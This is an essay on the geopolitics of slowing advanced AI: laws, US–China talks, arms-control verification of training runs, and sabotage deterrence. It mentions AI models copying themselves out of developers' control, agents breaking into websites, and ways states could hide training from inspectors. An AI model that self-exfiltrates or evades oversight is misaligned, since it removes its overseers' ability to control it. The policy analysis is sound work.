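The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", but it does not regulate the pace of development. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to demand that it withdraw a model from the European market. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which rival states fear most.

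California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, for example in hiring, and has little effect on the speed of a race.

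None of these laws could enforce a halt, but they make progress harder to hide. An engineer in San Francisco who believes her company is secretly breaking an international agreement could already report the danger under California law if it were serious enough. Knowing this gives a foreign government somewhat more reason to trust an American promise.

The Trump administration wants to override US states' AI laws because it considers a patchwork of rules a burden in the competition with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that passed them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override needs Congress or the courts.

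The effect on coordination depends on what would replace the state laws. California cannot make an agreement with China, and only a federal law or a treaty could bind developers in all fifty states. Replacing state duties with national ones would therefore strengthen an American promise. But if a federal law abolished the state duties without replacing them, the public would lose some of its few sources of information about what American laboratories are doing.

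### Which government can make the more credible promise

China's government appears better able than America's to make its companies obey. It controls the courts and much of the financial system, needs no support from an opposition party, and can keep a policy for longer than an American presidential term. An American president would have to persuade Congress to pass a law and then defend it in court against companies arguing that code is speech. The next president could also abandon a commitment that rested only on a predecessor's signature, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the Iran nuclear agreement.

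The case for liberal states is that people have little reason to trust a ruler's promises when nobody can stop him from breaking them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast illustrate this in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had often failed to repay loans, so lenders offered them little. The revolution of 1688 limited the king's power by giving Parliament control over taxes and spending. This made the government's promise to repay believable, so it could borrow far more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

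Free newspapers, courts and opposition parties also make cheating harder to hide. James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can send clearer signals because voters may punish them for backing down. Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior party members in some autocracies can also punish a leader this way, if they can remove the leader from office. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far that still applies to China, because Xi has concentrated power and abolished the presidential term limit.

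Suppose a liberal state has a 60 percent chance of making all its companies comply with a halt and a 10 percent chance of running a secret project. If the two chances are independent, a rival should be 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent sure that the state will really stop. If an authoritarian state has a 95 percent chance of making its companies comply but a 50 percent chance of cheating, the rival should be only 47.5 percent sure. In the first trust dilemma above, where a state needs to be at least 50 percent sure, the weaker but more open government would be more credible. If the authoritarian state's chance of cheating were 40 percent, its figure would rise to 57 percent and it would be more credible than the liberal state.

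The United States therefore most needs a law that lets it stop its own companies, while China most needs to let outsiders check that it has stopped its companies.

### Policing dangerous inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a general case for much stronger powers of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials such as glass and batteries. Governments could not have banned those materials, and among billions of people somebody would have used the bomb.

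Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, no authority can solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction. Bostrom thinks two capacities could protect against most technologies that would otherwise cause such devastation. Preventive policing would stop individuals before they act, and global governance would stop states from driving each other into disaster.

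A race to superintelligence mainly requires global governance, because the danger comes from governments and large companies that each fear coming second. Preventive policing would matter more if a dangerous model became small enough to run on a home computer. Bostrom imagines an extreme version of such policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks for signs of forbidden work, and officers review suspicious cases. He suggests that a vulnerable world might require this, but he does not propose adopting it now and acknowledges that rulers could abuse it.

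The main objection is the danger of lasting totalitarian rule. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian regimes fell or softened partly because freer countries survived alongside them and because new leaders lost faith in the system. A world government with perfect surveillance would have no foreign rivals and could screen its future leaders for loyalty. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

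Whether to adopt global surveillance can be a close choice even if it greatly reduces the danger from technology. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year without surveillance and 0.1 percent with it, but surveillance adds a 0.3 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. Over 50 years, the risk of catastrophe without surveillance is about 22 percent. With surveillance, the risk of either disaster is about 18 percent, and three quarters of that risk comes from tyranny. Surveillance therefore helps only a little if permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction, but a lot if it is much less bad.

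Governments can avoid part of Bostrom's choice while advanced AI still needs large data centres, because they could inspect a few hundred buildings without monitoring individuals. If better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on a few chips, inspecting buildings would no longer be enough, and the choice would become much harder to avoid.

### What surveillance is worth to rulers

Rulers may want AI to watch their own people, whatever a rival state does, and their purchases can also advance the technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more after unrest, and those purchases helped to suppress later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers.

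More capable AI could do work that now needs thousands of loyal officers, such as reading messages, following conversations and deciding whom to investigate. Democracies can also be tempted to use AI this way, and mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon.

This benefit makes rulers want the technology to exist, but not necessarily want to build it first. In the earlier example with no risk of catastrophe, winning was worth 100, losing was worth −100, and nobody building AGI was worth 0. If surveillance is worth 30 to a ruler, and the loser can buy or copy the winner's system, winning becomes worth 130 and losing −70. The gap between winning and losing is still 200, but the ruler now gives up more by agreeing that nobody should build AGI. If only the winner could have the system, the gap would rise to 230.

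Rulers who already have effective surveillance may gain little from AGI and could lose a great deal if it escaped their control. They may find an agreement that limits only the most advanced systems easier to accept than a broad ban on AI, because it would let them keep their cameras and existing software. Such an agreement would not help the people they watch.

### Nationalisation or regulation

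Aschenbrenner expects the US government to run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no private company could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and none should control it. A single national project would also end the competition among American companies, which causes much of the danger in Gan's model, and would let the government stop development with one order.

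An American president could not take over the AI companies by order alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in its latest funding round before the June suspension, close to a year's American military spending. The company's researchers could also resign as soon as the government bought it.

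The political risks of merging the projects may matter more than the price. Forethought, a research group, concludes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a merger would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Competing companies can expose each other's failures, and an official who wants a model for an illegal purpose has to persuade a company that may refuse, as Anthropic did. China's government would also see a national project as a decision to race, whatever its stated purpose.

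A government can control much of what a company does without owning it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the US government to do this by combining security requirements, contracts, oversight and restrictions on particular companies as its concerns grow. China has long separated ownership from control. In 2023 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, and such stakes can come with a board seat and influence over decisions.

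Regulation is a better choice than nationalisation for a government that wants to slow down together with a rival. The government could require a licence to train large models and grant it only to developers that meet a published standard. This would let it stop every company while leaving records that courts, journalists and perhaps foreign inspectors could examine. Nationalisation would also let the government hide the work and direct it towards military aims, and both abilities would make its promises harder to believe. The case for nationalisation would be stronger if foreign spies were stealing every new model and the companies could not stop them. Even then, the government could guard the buildings and vet the staff without owning the laboratories.

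## Promises between rivals: commitment and verification

Two governments may both prefer joint restraint to a race and still fail to agree on it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. He gives two main answers, which also apply to races that harm both sides. States have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both would like to keep.

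### Why willing rivals may not reach a deal

A government whose laboratory has found a much better way to train AI cannot prove its lead without giving the method away, so its rival may keep demanding terms that the leading state will not accept. Japan faced a similar difficulty on the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but it could not use them to win concessions. The Russians would have dismissed a claim of strength as a bluff, and explaining the plan would have ruined it.

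A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make its promise believable because it may later gain by breaking it. Fearon stresses that this can happen even when each state knows the other's strength and aims perfectly, since no higher authority can enforce a deal between them. The problem is especially severe when the deal itself shifts power. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Germany take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderlands in return for a promise of peace. Without those defences, Czechoslovakia could not resist when Germany occupied Prague six months later.

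Suppose a leader and a laggard have to divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. The leader could force a confrontation now (an all-out race, sanctions or a war, for example) with a 70 percent chance of taking everything. Confrontation would reduce each side's payoff by 10 a year, so the leader would expect 60 a year, or 600 in total, and the laggard 20 a year. Both would do better with a permanent 70–30 split.

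Now suppose the split comes with a pause in AI development that lets the laggard overtake the leader. After a year, the laggard would have the 70 percent chance and could expect 60 a year from a confrontation, so it would leave the leader no more than 40. Even if the laggard gave up the entire 100 in the first year, the leader would end up with at most 460, so it refuses the pause. The laggard may sincerely promise to keep to the 70–30 split, but both sides know the laggard would gain by reopening the bargain a year later.

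If the pause reduced the leader's chance only to 60 percent, the leader could get as much as 730, and the two could agree. The commitment problem therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power, and Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind all three kinds that Fearon describes. Governments can reduce the problem by choosing terms that keep their relative positions roughly stable. An American offer of advanced chips in return for Chinese restraint would shift power toward China, because China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed.

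A first-mover advantage can also prevent a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of later retaliation, which supports restraint in RAND's repeated game, cannot deter either of them because the victim would be dead.

Fearon's condition for such a failure can be applied to a halt in AI development. Suppose two rival states are dividing benefits worth 100, all of which go to whichever state dominates the other. One state has a 70 percent chance of dominating if it breaks the halt first and a 40 percent chance if its rival does, and breaking the halt costs either state 10. The first state will keep the halt only if its share is at least 60, and the rival only if its share is at least 50. No division can satisfy both, because those shares add up to 110.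 If breaking the halt cost each state 20, they would need only 50 and 40, and an agreement would be possible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arming is not inherently hard to observe, because a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access to its territory. If inspectors would catch any violation at once, neither state would need to trust the other. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot fully explain why states so seldom limit their arms.

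According to one explanation, a workable agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain by breaking the agreement and using what they found. These two requirements often conflict.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how likely detection must be to meet the first requirement. Suppose a year of secret work costs a state 2 and has a 20 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so cheating has an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10. The state receives a reward worth 20 for keeping the agreement. It loses the reward if the project succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the project fails but the rival detects it. With a chance of detection *τ*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*), which equals the expected gain of 10 when *τ* is 37.5 percent.

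If the weapon were worth 110, detection would have to be certain, and above that value no inspection would be enough. A government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance may be in this position. Better monitoring works best with governments that see the gains from AGI as large but limited.

Now suppose that satellites and spies alone would detect 30 percent of violations, and that adding inspectors would raise this to 60 percent, enough to make the inspected state comply. But the inspectors may also learn where that state's best engineers work and how to disable its data centres. If the agreement is worth 50 to the inspecting state, and this knowledge raises the value of a confrontation from 40 to 55, the inspecting state will break the deal.

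After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction prevented inspectors from reassuring other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

AI makes the trade-off harder in some ways. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to check that a run is legal also learns how to repeat it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that limits on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to agree on when the two uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then have to look almost everywhere. AI increasingly fits that description, though the largest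 training runs still take place in a few buildings.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can prompt rivals to try arms control. Rivals that already had informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second group, so a serious AI agreement between them would probably need close inspection from the start.

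### What outsiders can check

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that states will work hard to cheat, but still conclude that outsiders could check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. In a RAND paper from the same year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices involved.

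The table compares the main methods. The times are rough, because rivals have not yet used most of these methods on each other's AI.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip sales | Large purchases, and chips that go missing | Weeks or months after delivery | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Satellite images | New data centres, power lines and cooling equipment | Often months before a site opens | Little that a rival cannot already photograph |
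| Electricity meters | A site working harder than its owner declares | Hours or days | When the owner runs large jobs |
| Checks on declared training runs | False statements about a run's size or content | Days or weeks | Possibly code, data and training methods |
| Devices on chips or network cables | Large undeclared runs | Minutes or days | Possibly whatever passes through the chips, if someone tampers with the device |
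| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Unpredictable | Whatever the staff know, including unrelated secrets |

The largest projects are easy to find because they use so much electricity. Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days takes thirty thousand chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. A thousand chips would draw only 1.4 megawatts and be easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building, but they would take more than three years to finish the same run.

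That protection weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then three years from now the thousand hidden chips could match the run in under five months. An agreement based on compute would therefore have to lower its limits regularly. Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count chips.

Chips already in use are also difficult to control. A register of new sales would miss the many chips already smuggled into China. Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they may not know what it is doing. The same chips could answer customers' questions during the day and run AI research agents at night, and a power meter might show little difference.

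Checking a declared training run requires closer access. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors choose some segments of the run at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 20 of 1,000 segments and the inspectors repeat 50, they have about a 64 percent chance of choosing at least one false segment.

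Inspectors also have to look for training runs that the developer never declared, by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period. They could protect the developer's secrets by repeating the training on sealed computers that report only whether the training record is true. Each government would first have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the machines.

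Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If each of three methods has a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret project within a year, and they fail independently, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will detect it. But if all three depend on the host government letting inspectors in, a single refusal can defeat them all. The speed of detection matters as much as the final probability. Detecting a twelve-month project after four months instead of eleven gives the other state eight months to respond before the project is finished, instead of one.

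### Three proposed agreements

The strictest of three recent proposals is a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025, and monitors smaller ones down to 10²². Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI.

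Even 16 chips, the most the limit allows, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two years at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. A much higher limit would let small hidden groups of chips break the ban. The research ban is harder to verify because it covers ideas that a few people could develop on ordinary computers.

A halt also leaves most of the chips in place, so a state that expels the inspectors could restart quickly. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. MIRI's draft therefore depends on members being ready to act against a violator, if necessary by sabotage or force.

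The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, favours managed slowing, a form of pacing, in its *AI 2040: Plan A*. Each side keeps benefiting from better AI, so it gives up less by complying than it would under a halt, and has more to lose if the agreement ends. But progress is harder to measure than compute. If a rule lets training compute grow by 50 percent a year, and algorithms also become twice as efficient each year, effective compute triples annually. Governments that wanted slower progress would have to measure algorithmic efficiency too, or set the compute limit low enough to offset the gains.

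In September 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposed graded warnings and responses, with stronger responses to greater dangers. A minor fault might require only a message to the other government, while a model copying itself out of its developer's control might trigger a joint emergency response.

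Graded responses help when monitoring produces false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If inspectors watch 100 sites and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one that month is 87 percent. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would not last long. Under a graded agreement, states could first ask about the alarm and inspect the site only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

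CICIR's approach requires the least trust because each state can report its own incidents without opening its laboratories. It also does the least to stop a race, because both states can develop AI at full speed until something goes wrong, and a state that fears embarrassment or punishment may not report it. In a trust dilemma, early warnings might build enough confidence for a stricter agreement, but in a prisoner's dilemma only limits backed by inspection and serious penalties for violations would change the incentive to race. MIRI's draft offers the most safety if states comply, but it is also the agreement a government would least want to keep while others broke it.

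### American and Chinese talks since 2023

The two governments have so far discussed AI's risks without limiting its development. The table compares their public accounts of five meetings. A meeting changes payoffs if it makes racing or restraint more or less rewarding, and it changes information if each side learns something about the other that it could not already see.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What it changed |
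|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A candid exchange on AI risks, including China's misuse of AI | An exchange on risks, and a protest against American restrictions | Information, slightly |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Neither |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A constructive relationship of strategic stability | The same | Neither |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Use of AI dialogue mechanisms to prevent misuse | Information, if the channel works |
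| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in all military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control, with no military limits named | Neither so far |

The talks grew out of a meeting between Xi and President Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Four people who attended the Geneva session told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

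Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind, as Washington now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Each government therefore expects an agreement to shift power towards the other, which is how a commitment problem begins. At Geneva, each side did at least learn what the other was worried about.

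In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side could still use AI elsewhere in nuclear command, such as to interpret warnings of an attack. Neither could verify that the other was keeping the promise, and neither had shown any wish to let software decide on a launch. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two sides could agree on something. He urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

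That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, American officials explored an emergency channel for AI. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries would build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with giving AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and described the competition as unchanged. A more practical setting for talks is useful, but by itself it gave neither government any information about the other's laboratories.

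The two sides held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI together with tariffs gives negotiators more to exchange, but a quarrel over trade could then interrupt talks about safety. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

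China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the result more broadly. He said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The difference matters because an American model that escapes its developer's control is an incident but not necessarily misuse.

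The channel could give each government information it now lacks, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. He suggests that one government could alert the other when, for example, an AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

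Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The transparency trade-off applies here on a small scale, because a useful warning would explain which flaw an agent exploited, and the recipient could exploit the same flaw before its owner repaired it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

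Chinese and US military officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such contacts can stop a misunderstanding at sea from becoming a battle, but they provide little information about who is training which AI model.

The clearest change in payoffs that autumn came from outside the talks, with the chip rule of 16 November. The rule reduced what China could achieve by racing, by making advanced models harder for Chinese companies to train. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it. Three days after the rule, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published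 its own account.

Bessent's claim about military AI rests on his own words. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, compares his claim with the Chinese foreign ministry's text, which speaks of preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The report also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even if human control were precisely defined, inspectors would struggle to verify it, because a weapon that waits for a human order may look identical to one that does not.

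Trump's remarks at and after the Shenzhen summit support both cooperation and competition. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some joint guardrails. He also said that he would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins". VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit itself. He may accept a few safety rules agreed directly with Xi, but he has ruled out a global regulator.

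China also rejects a slowdown, though for different reasons. Its foreign ministry responded coolly when American laboratory chiefs called for one in September, and its experts objected to powerful companies setting the pace. Amodei's proposal includes tighter chip controls, so it would keep China behind rather than let it catch up. Beijing might respond differently to a pause that applied equally to both countries and did not lock in the American lead, but Washington would then have more reason to refuse.

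Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expected the leaders to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An agreed list of AI incidents that each government must report would be a modest result, but it would give both governments more information than another statement about human control.

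## Threats of sabotage and preventive attack

Even without an agreement, a state may hold back because it fears that a rival would sabotage or attack its AI project. Katzke and Futerman treat that fear as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a policy based on the same fear. Hendrycks directs the American research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

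Under a policy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens a preventive attack, which aims to stop a danger before it is fully formed.

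The policy rests on four premises:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
- They can disable it.
- They would rather attack it than let it succeed.
- They can keep the resulting conflict limited.

### When the threat deters

Suppose holding back is worth 0 to a state. The state gains *G* if it races undisturbed and loses *K* if a rival sabotages its project, which happens with probability *q*. The expected payoff of racing is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qK*. The threat of sabotage deters the state when this payoff is negative, which is when *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *K*). The table shows this threshold when *G* is 3.

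| *K* | What sabotage costs the state | Racing is deterred when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the project, which it would also lose by holding back | 100%, so never |
| 1 | The project, plus wasted money and equipment | 75% |
| 9 | The project, plus wide damage to its economy or armed forces | 25% |

The probability *q* depends on the rival's judgment as well as its strength. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the project in time, a 75 percent chance of then deciding to act, and a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it acts, then *q* is 42 percent, which is enough to deter racing when *K* is 9 but not when *K* is 1.

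In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would deter states. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having it sabotaged, which puts *K* near zero. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat is useful even if a state races anyway, because it would slow the race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

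Sabotage may also delay a project rather than end it, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues. If success a year late is still worth 2 and repairs cost 1, a state gains 1 even if it is sabotaged, so it races no matter how likely sabotage is.

Deterrence by denial raises *q* by making a project likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment raises *K* by adding other harm. MIRI expects denial to be too weak, so governments would have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A *K* of 9 therefore deters more easily than a *K* of 1 only because it includes the threat of a much wider conflict. Cautious leaders might give up at a lower *q* than the formula requires to avoid risking a war, but leaders who feared conquest might race even at a higher *q*.

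### Seeing the project in time

A red line is an action that a state says it will respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw one at recursive self-improvement by a huge fleet of AI systems working without people. They say that under most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

Laboratories could approach that line gradually, handing a little more work to coding agents each month without any one step seeming to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike, by contrast, is unmistakable. MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and that connecting a model to other software after training can make it more capable. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

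Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders knowing.

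In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that a government could miss a real breakthrough, or see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and take this for a race to superintelligence. A government that watches chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

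False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies judge correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the rival is close or not. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 percent. An attack based on that evidence alone would probably hit a project that was not close to superintelligence. A government might still attack if it expected to be conquered after failing to act on a real warning.

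Closer observation has its own risks. A spy, like an inspector, may learn how to copy a project, so Arnold warns that monitoring can be hard to tell from theft. The project's owner may also spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who co-wrote the commentary, repeats its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

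Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. MAIM does not create that uncertainty, but a declared readiness to attack gives officials a standing reason to act on an uncertain warning, and gives the other side a reason to fear that they will.

### Disabling the project

Leading AI projects need data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that a capable state could disrupt any leading project today, and that protecting one would take so much time and money that its owner would fall behind.

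Mazarr doubts this because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners could rebuild, move their work elsewhere or spread it across several sites. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Such games partly reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

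A state that is behind may only need to delay the leader. Epoch AI found that the United States led China by an average of seven months, so a six-month delay would remove most of that lead. China would then have to repeat the attack whenever the United States pulled ahead again. China rents some of its computing power in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, so an American attack on those centres could draw in states that were not racing.

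MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Its supporters want governments to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, and to build them in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr wants the United States to protect, hide and disperse its AI infrastructure instead. Protection lowers *q*, which makes racing more attractive, but it also makes a preventive attack less tempting. The more someone fears war relative to superintelligence, the more they will therefore tend to favour protecting data centres.

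### Choosing to attack

A state also has to believe that coming second would be worse than attacking. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers the case where the United States leads. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a sequence of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

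China might not see the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would have little reason to risk a war.

Coming second in the race to AGI may also be survivable. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to outlast AGI because a state planning a disarming strike could not test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government could therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could not carry out.

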